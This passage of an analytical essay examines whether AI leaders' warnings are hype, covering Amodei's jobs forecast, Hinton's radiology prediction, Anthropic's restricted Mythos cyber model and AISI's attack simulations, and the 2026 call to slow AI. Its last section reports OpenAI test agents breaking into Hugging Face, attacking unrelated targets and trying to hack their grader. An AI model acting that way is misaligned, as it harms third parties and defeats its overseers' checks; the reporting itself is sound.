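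Amodei has a conflict of interest too, and it is more awkward here than in the debate over extinction. The charge of hype is strongest when the warning is about jobs, because many businesses would buy a model that could do their junior staff's work, whereas the risk of extinction gives them no reason to buy one. Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code. He also told Axios that the government might take about 3 percent of AI companies' revenue each time someone uses a model and redistribute it, which he admitted was not in his economic interest. The proposal would cost Anthropic little until it became law. In June 2026 Anthropic went further and announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI*).

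Amodei defended the warning by saying that AI companies have a duty to be honest about what is coming, and that workers are "already a little bit better off" if they know. When critics say he is hyping his product, he asks them to consider "what if they're right?" That question alone would justify almost any alarm, but Amodei has also given a detailed account of how the harm could happen. The strength of his reply depends on what people can do with the information. A government warned in 2025 has time to design wage insurance or collect better data, but a 22-year-old looking for a first job in accounting has fewer options, particularly if the neighbouring professions are shrinking too.

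The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, replied "Then stop" to people who warn that the AI they build and sell will take your job. Amodei told Axios that AI development is a train that nobody can stop, only steer. If he is right that competitors would carry on, Anthropic's withdrawal would save few jobs, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument because it justifies continuing to sell AI.

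### Employment so far

Unemployment in the United States was 4.2 percent when Amodei spoke. In November 2026 it was 4.0 percent, according to Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). But the job market was weaker than the lower rate suggests. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected about 90,000 new ones, and that the labour force had shrunk by 1 million in a year. A shrinking labour force can lower the rate because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Even if all 1 million had stayed and failed to find jobs, however, the rate would be only about 4.6 percent, in a labour force of roughly 170 million.

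A national average can hide trouble in particular occupations, so Anthropic's researchers looked at the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. In a study that Fortune (2026) described in March, they estimated that they would clearly detect a rise in unemployment from 3 to 6 percent in those occupations, but they had not seen one. McCrory's update in July also found that unemployment had not worsened in exposed occupations compared with others. This is good evidence against mass layoffs but weaker evidence about graduates, because official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job and don't count those who have never had a job under any occupation.

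The best-known evidence on young workers is an August 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford, based on monthly records from ADP, a company that processes pay for millions of Americans. They compared workers of different ages in occupations with more and less exposure to AI, before and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations had held steady or grown. Because the researchers compared workers within the same firm, a company's general troubles cannot explain the gap, and it remained when they left out technology firms. McCrory also reports weaker hiring of young people in these roles.

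The Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks the mix of occupations across the whole economy, found no such break. It measures how many workers would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. In October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, it reported that the mix was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

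In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) also found no detectable effect on employment. They work for the investment firm Apollo, and Slok is a prominent advocate of the Jevons argument. They followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and compared changes after 2023 in occupations where people use Claude heavily with changes in the rest. Real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the heavily exposed occupations, with the largest effect among the lowest earners and none among the highest. Employers may be saving money by holding down wages instead of cutting jobs, a harm Amodei's forecast did not mention.

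These findings conflict less than they appear to. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation and their number falls by 13 percent, total employment falls by only 1.3 percent. A study of whole occupations could easily miss a drop that small, and a study of the entire economy almost certainly would.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises the most recent figures, from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a new non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019 (about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that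 use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed in the broader economy.

The shortfall is about 4.5 percent of white-collar jobs. Suppose that a third of the jobs on the old path were entry-level, that every missing job was one of them, and that AI caused the whole gap. Entry-level jobs would then be down by about 13 percent, roughly halfway to a partial hit. All three assumptions favour Amodei. However, his account did not require steady progress. Axios described companies first leaving posts unfilled and then replacing people "almost overnight", so we would expect a slow start whether or not he is right. The forecast is still unresolved, with some evidence for the direction of the change and very little for its size.

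By the same figures, Amodei's two numbers fit together only if he meant office work very broadly or expected the losses to spread to other jobs. Raising unemployment from 4 to 10 percent would put about 10 million more people out of work. If the country has only 32 million white-collar jobs, halving the entry-level ones could do that only if nearly two-thirds of the 32 million were entry-level. Anthropic's economists use a broader category, knowledge work, which covers 62 percent of workers. Under that definition, only about a fifth of the jobs would have to be entry-level.

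### Why missing jobs are hard to blame on AI

Companies usually have to explain layoffs, and researchers can count the people who left, but a job that a company never advertised leaves no such record. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", so they have to estimate the missing jobs by extending an old employment trend. Their estimate depends on the years they chose, and it cannot by itself explain why employment departed from that trend.

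Several other causes affected the same jobs at about the same time. Technology and finance companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and higher interest rates made expansion more expensive. The researchers mention both and caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. The report's subtitle, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is more definite. The timing is another reason for care, because white-collar employment began falling in April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and few companies could have used it to replace anyone.

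A 2025 study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, summarised by All4Ed (2026), found that young graduates' chances of finding a job had been declining for decades, since before the pandemic and AI. Gad Levanon, chief economist at Burning Glass, blames their difficulties on a long-term oversupply of graduates as well as AI, according to BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*.

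Some companies also hire fewer people because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not it can do it yet. In 2025 Axios reported that executives were pausing job listings until they knew whether AI could do the work, and disclosed that its own managers had to explain why AI couldn't do a job before they could fill it. Amodei's forecast could have strengthened such expectations and so helped bring about some of what it predicted. Payroll and postings data can't distinguish hiring cuts caused by these expectations from cuts caused by what AI can already do.

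The organisations involved also have interests here. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US began with more than $500 million for retraining and related work, and that its anchor partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. Because RAISE US exists to help workers through AI's disruption, it has some reason to find disruption. This is less of a worry because its researchers openly mention causes other than AI.

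### Hinton and the radiologists

Amodei's deadline is years away, but both deadlines in Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists have now passed. At a conference in Toronto in the autumn of 2016, Hinton advised that people stop training radiologists. He compared the profession to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would overtake radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The five years ended in 2021, and the ten ended in the autumn of 2026.

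Demand for radiologists grew instead. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and average pay was about $520,000, almost 50 percent more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since Hinton's remark. Mayo's radiologists widely used AI to sharpen images, measure organs and flag possible problems.

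The formula above helps explain why. One study of radiologists in three hospitals found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to other doctors and patients, supervising scans and teaching. If software took over all the interpretation, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many cases, and they would all still be employed if demand rose by a little over half. Cheaper and faster scans make such a rise plausible.

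Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That describes the technology fairly, but he had also told medical schools and hospitals how to respond to it, and for that advice the rest of a radiologist's work mattered as much as the images. He now says that more efficient doctors would lead people to use more health care, which is the point he missed. In a June 2025 interview he was still giving career advice. He expected AI to replace people in routine intellectual work and suggested training as a plumber, because machines will take longer to master physical skills.

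### When people act on the forecast

Radiology shows how such a forecast can do harm even if it is right about the technology. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped admitting trainees at the end of 2016, about five classes of new radiologists would be missing by now. The specialty, which already struggles to fill its vacancies, would have about 5,000 fewer doctors, given roughly 1,000 training places a year.

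Hospitals ignored the advice, but some students seem to have been influenced by the general alarm. In a study published in 2019, Bo Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian medical students, about two-thirds of whom expected AI to reduce the demand for radiologists. Of the students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, a sixth said anxiety about AI would keep them from considering it. The survey recorded only the students' intentions, and they had heard many people besides Hinton.

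Huang's example of the young person who skips college raises the same worry. How strong a forecast would have to be to justify that choice depends on what the student gives up. Suppose a degree leaves her $500,000 better off over her life if office jobs survive, and $100,000 worse off if they do not. The degree is worth taking unless the chance of the bad outcome is above

500,000 / (500,000 + 100,000) ≈ 83 percent.

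These amounts are invented, but with similar ones, a warning that AI "could" eliminate half of entry-level jobs falls far short of the threshold. It may be enough to justify a decision with less at stake, such as learning to use AI tools or choosing a broad degree over a narrow one. Amodei did not tell anyone to skip college. Axios suggested only that people in vulnerable jobs might reflect on their career path, which is much milder than Hinton's instruction to stop training a whole profession.

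Employers can make Hinton's mistake more easily than students can, because a company that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately and discovers the shortage of experienced staff years later. Levanon already expects fewer economists to start as research assistants and more to enter the profession with graduate degrees. If AI needs experienced people to check its work for longer than Amodei expects, those people will still have to be trained.

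## Anthropic restricts its Mythos model, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to sell to the public. It was a general-purpose language model, but it was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that attackers use to break into computers. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement about GPT-2, and now their own company was withholding a model because people might misuse it.

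This case allows a better test of the hype objection than the earlier ones did, because outsiders could test Mythos almost immediately and software flaws leave public records that anyone can count. Warnings about extinction or mass unemployment can take years to check.

### A model for defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. Another had been in FFmpeg, a common video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers had fixed both before Anthropic described them.

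Finding such flaws used to take rare expertise, which limited how many people could attack important software. Anthropic argued that models like Mythos would remove that limit, and that cyberattacks of all kinds could become much more frequent and destructive. It expected other developers to reach the same level before long, including some that might be less careful. But these models can also help people repair software, and Anthropic wanted those people to have access first.

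It therefore gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and Jensen Huang's company Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They would use it to search their own programs and open-source software (code anyone can read and reuse). Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

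Anthropic's tone was calmer in its *System Card* (2026), a technical report published the same day. The company judged the risk of catastrophe from Mythos to be low, even though the model was more capable than any it had trained before. It also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous models, did not require it to restrict Mythos. It chose to do so because it was worried about a wave of cyberattacks.

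Anthropic's firmest claims were about what the model could already do. It wrote that such abilities would not take long to spread and that the consequences "could be severe" if they did, but it gave no probability or date.

Anthropic aimed to eventually release models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on a less capable Claude Opus model. In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. It set no measurable standard for them in either document, which left it to decide when it had met its own condition.

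### "Incredible marketing"

About two weeks after the announcement, Sam Altman told the journalist Ashlee Vance that the restriction was "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, was about to drop it on your head, and now "will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". That sum matches the credits Anthropic was giving away, so for the first few months Anthropic was paying, not its customers. Altman could be right, but he is a poor witness because he sells a competing model, runs the company that withheld GPT-2, and signed the extinction statement himself.

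Security specialists who had no rival model to sell made similar complaints. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He wrote that so many reporters had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically that people now assumed Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, which he said was untrue. He also objected that Anthropic released too few details for anyone to check its claims. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, noticed that the launch came with little evidence and began keeping his own count of Anthropic's discoveries.

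These remarks rest on the argument that a model is dangerous because it is capable, so a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that it has the capability they pay for. Refusing to sell the model makes this claim more persuasive than an ordinary advertisement, because it looks like a sacrifice. It also makes the model scarce, which turns access into a mark of importance. News outlets then spread the claim for free.

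Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, applied the argument to investors as well as customers in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), written in October as Anthropic prepared to list its shares. He wrote that companies which have raised so much money need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could cause extinction. He also argued that people who believe AI could destroy civilisation will easily believe it can answer their email. Serazio thinks a warning can help sell the product even when the danger is real, whether or not the speaker means it to, and he does not accuse anyone of lying.

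His own research fits this argument awkwardly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised empowerment and efficiency. Companies evidently prefer to advertise AI by showing everyday uses, such as organising a book club. The warnings may reach a different audience, though, since few investors choose shares because of a television commercial.

The objection is stronger against Mythos than against the talk of extinction that Serazio had in mind. A warning that AI could kill everyone gives a buyer little reason to think it will handle their email. Mythos is dangerous because it can find flaws in software, a skill that a bank's security department wants to buy, so Anthropic could not have described the danger without advertising the product.

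People who call the warning hype may mean that it worked as advertising, that Anthropic intended it to, or that it was exaggerated. It almost certainly did work as advertising. Anthropic's intention is hard to establish without internal documents. The charge of exaggeration is the most serious of the three and the easiest to check.

### What the restriction cost Anthropic

Defenders answer that a company that wanted sales would have sold the model. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model, its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, and every month of restriction meant lost revenue from ordinary customers. Giving up that revenue is better evidence that Anthropic believed its own warning than signing an open letter would be.

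The restriction probably did not cost Anthropic very much. A credit costs Anthropic less than its face value, since Anthropic sets the price, and the partners were large customers who might later pay for a lot of use. The restriction was also a delay, since Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, called it the best model available to the public. Since October, security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks have been able to apply to use newer models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer automatic blocks.

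Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, also defended the original decision. He wrote that OpenAI held GPT-2 back out of general caution, because it did not know what the model might do. He thought the danger from Mythos was concrete, because anyone with a credit card could have used it to find unknown flaws in nearly all the software that matters. The distinction is a good one, but it assumes Anthropic described the model accurately, which the critics doubted.

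Another reply is that a claim's truth does not depend on the motive for making it, as with Bruce Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. Anthropic might have made the same announcement about a less impressive model, so the announcement alone is not strong evidence. An outside test is much stronger evidence, because a weaker model would have done worse on it.

### The British tests

The most useful test came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Britain set up in 2023 to examine advanced models. Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that AISI's job was to find out whether the model was a real step up, not to judge Anthropic's motives. AISI had been testing the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier ones.

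AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to find and use a weakness in a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. On easier tasks, Mythos did no better than its competitors. UC Today notes that it completed more than 85 percent of the "apprentice" tasks, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

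The harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed to finish a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

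| Model | Company network | Industrial equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the gap between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. The simulated networks also had no staff defending them, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

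These results rule out the strongest form of the hype charge, that there was nothing unusual about the model. They also support part of what Schneier wrote, because Anthropic's lead was short: by late May a competitor had matched the first version's score on the company network. AISI did not directly compare how well the models find unknown flaws in real software, which was Schneier's subject. The best-known figure on that subject comes from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing Mythos. Anthropic reported that this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. This comparison shows a large improvement over Anthropic's previous model but does not include other companies' models.

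AISI's wider measurements also bear on Anthropic's forecast that such abilities would soon spread. The institute estimates the longest cyber task, measured in hours of an expert's time, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two models completed nearly all of them, so AISI could no longer tell how far their abilities went.

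### Washington intervenes

Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with US officials, and in its April announcement it asked governments to help assess and reduce the national-security risks of such models. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create any licensing requirement.

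On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies can supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Altman had said OpenAI would lean towards broad release, but it initially limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that these interventions amounted to a licensing system in practice.

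The order came about two months after the Mythos announcement, which may have encouraged it, but the timing alone cannot establish that. If it did, the result is hard to call regulatory capture, because Anthropic lost the use of its two best products for 19 days under a power it had not asked anyone to use in the announcement. Early government access could still favour large companies over time, because they have the staff to deal with officials. But unlike ordinary advertising, presenting a product as a matter of national security carries the risk that the government will treat it as one.

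### 100,000 vulnerabilities

Most publicly known vulnerabilities receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's total for the year reached 100,222 on 13 November 2026. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Both totals exceeded the 96,000 that experts had projected in September for all of 2026.

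Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. Some of it comes from more organisations being able to issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, considers raw totals a misleading guide to risk because some flaws are more useful to attackers than others.

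Very little of the increase came from Anthropic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity credited the company with 442 CVEs, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. He took this as a sign that Glasswing had fallen short of its publicity, and it does count against the idea that Mythos alone changed computer security. But Anthropic had also predicted that others would soon have similar tools, and a doubling that came almost entirely from others is roughly what we would expect if that prediction was correct.

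Attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, and Garrity concluded that Anthropic's account of the danger did not fit the evidence. This is a weak test of that account, because Anthropic feared what attackers would do with a model like Mythos, and these are flaws that defenders found and reported. They often did so to get the flaws repaired before an attack, so if the project worked perfectly, attackers would use none of them.

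### How many flaws attackers used

The share of all known vulnerabilities that attackers exploit is a better guide, and VulnCheck found that it had stayed at about 1.4 percent. That sounds reassuring. But a steady share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws:

48,150 × 0.014 ≈ 670 in 2025

100,222 × 0.014 ≈ 1,400 by mid-November 2026

These figures are rough, and Zero Day Clock advises against dividing one count by the other, because the change in who can issue CVE numbers raised the number of published flaws without affecting the number that attackers use. A separate count by Google avoids this problem and points the same way. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig (2026), in *Google*). The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

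Google's researchers found attackers making faster use of already published flaws, possibly with the help of AI. They did not find a flood of attacks on previously unknown flaws, the danger Anthropic had emphasised most. One example is a serious flaw that an AI research agent discovered in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more were doing so within a week. Defenders were using the AI in this case, but its discovery also helped attackers, because publishing a flaw informs everyone and many users are slow to install fixes.

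The figures support Anthropic's warning that exploitation would increase, but they do not show that attacks became more destructive, because they count exploited flaws rather than damage. Anthropic's worst case also depended on someone releasing a model like Mythos without adequate safeguards. Seven months without a disaster is not much evidence against that worst case, and it doesn't prove that the restriction prevented a disaster.

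### How many flaws anyone fixed

The results are least flattering on Anthropic's promise that Glasswing would help defenders. The company keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown of the version dated 2 November.

| Status | Flaws |
|---|---|
| All findings, most of them unchecked | 37,966 |
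| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to developers | 193 |
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

By this count, developers had fixed about 4 percent of the distinct flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and advertises its products beside the analysis, called the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the numbers against Anthropic's own dashboard and found 629 repairs, about 12 percent of the flaws reported. The dashboard's figure is higher because it includes cases in which developers published a repair without answering Anthropic. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, and outsiders cannot see those repairs.

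Even a repair rate of 12 percent is low, and it does not seem to be improving. In May Anthropic wrote that developers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, or 14 percent, and that it expected many more repairs soon. The comparison is imperfect because the November figures include minor flaws and many recent reports. Anthropic had foreseen the difficulty, writing in May that finding flaws had become easy and that the limit was now how quickly people could check and repair them. By then some developers had already asked it to slow down.

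Anthropic also overstated how serious the flaws were. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's developers had rated. Claude had put 91.5 percent in the two most serious categories, while the developers had put only 51.3 percent there. Anthropic's own figures from May show a similar gap. People, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated as serious and found that 91 percent were real but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic's headline numbers of serious flaws in open-source software should therefore be reduced by roughly 40 percent. People had still confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws by May.

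In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports straight to developers who had asked for them, and those developers had to sort the real flaws from the false ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still undecided. Curl is one of the 680 projects Anthropic has contacted, and others may have had better results. Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

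## The call to slow AI development, September to December 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos because people might use it to attack computers. By late August 2026, OpenAI was explaining an attack that its AI agents had carried out without anyone ordering it. During a test of OpenAI's models, a group of the agents broke into Hugging Face, whose website hosts many of the world's AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation on 26 August. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it gave people who feared losing control of AI a concrete example.

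### A resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. The post had 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

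Coxon anticipated the objection that such warnings are hype. In his next post he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030 or so, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private. He was well placed to know what his colleagues said, so his account is good evidence of what they believe, though much weaker evidence that they are right.

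Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. He considered current models a low risk, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*. He feared instead superintelligence arising through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight the next day that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

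Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A company doing that is unlikely to want its head of alignment to announce that it has no plan, so the exchange is some evidence against the claim that Anthropic staged the alarm. The posts reached far more people than most earlier warnings had, though only polls can show what the public thought of them.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

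On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He thought people could easily dismiss the attack because it did little damage, but that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents might have caused a catastrophe.

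This second reason led him to warn that, within six months to a year, a swarm like that might be able to seize the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He assumed that agents' abilities would grow faster than the safeguards.

Amodei did not sign the 2023 pause letter, and in the essay he argued that a pause made little sense then. The models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently on their own, so working on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believed an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument than the pause letter offered, because he could say what the time was for. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which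 was well behind OpenAI in 2023 and was leading the race by September 2026.

Pacing, as he defined it, does not mean that companies stop training models. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, about as much access as an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, and it reports incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and on its own.
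2. *Coordination among democracies.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast unchecked AI progress can go. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The other AI leaders responded within hours. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Altman's endorsement was worth more than Musk's because it included a promise that outsiders could later check, while Musk committed himself to nothing, as Grech (2026)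 observed in *Dario Is Right*.

OpenAI had already been moving in this direction. A few days before the essay, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international rules for deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was considering a slowdown, and that the company had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards.

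### How far the plan allows for China

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei limited his own proposal by arguing that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead is six months, they can slow down by six months in total before a Chinese project catches up. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. To gain that time without falling behind, American companies would need a lead that long, or China would have to slow down too.

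The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks the lead is far too short. He works at the AI Futures Project, headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail.

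Bauschard objected to the limit on different grounds. He accepted that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complained that Amodei never specified what a "lead" is. A country might have the best model while its rival has more factories, drones or engineers, and a slightly better model does not win a war by itself. He also accused Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese state. That charge is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they kept control.

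Others thought that even a limited slowdown would help China. Leavy (2026) titled his UnHerd article *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei's answer is that the slowdown would be limited, but the limit works only if American companies can tell how far ahead they are, and a rival has good reason to hide its best work.

Some Chinese researchers also see little point in slowing down alone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) includes Zhang's translation of a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his specialised programming within six months to a year. He wrote that slowing his work would achieve nothing, because other companies' models would still develop and end his career. Amodei reasons about Chinese laboratories in much the same way. Liu also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic to control the most advanced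 AI, and such distrust would make the third step of Amodei's plan harder.

### The case against slowing down

Jensen Huang answered the warnings in an interview with CBS about a week after the essay. He gave a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030 and said that the people spreading such fears "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", although he did not know their motives. Amodei did not predict in his essay that the world would end by 2030. The closest thing to such a prediction was Coxon's report that his colleagues thought AI *could* kill everyone by then. Huang could rule that out completely only by showing that it is impossible, which is a much stronger claim than Hubinger's 10 percent.

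Huang argues that safety is an engineering problem. At a G20 event earlier in September he said that governments should regulate actual harm instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm", and he compared AI to cars, which became safer as they advanced. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, reports that on 28 September Nvidia released software to keep AI agents within their permitted limits, and that one of its vice presidents said it could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. So Nvidia treats rogue agents as a practical problem and offers a product to address it. The comparison with cars is less helpful for the larger danger, because engineers learned from crashes that each killed a few people, whereas Amodei and Hubinger fear a first failure too large to learn from.

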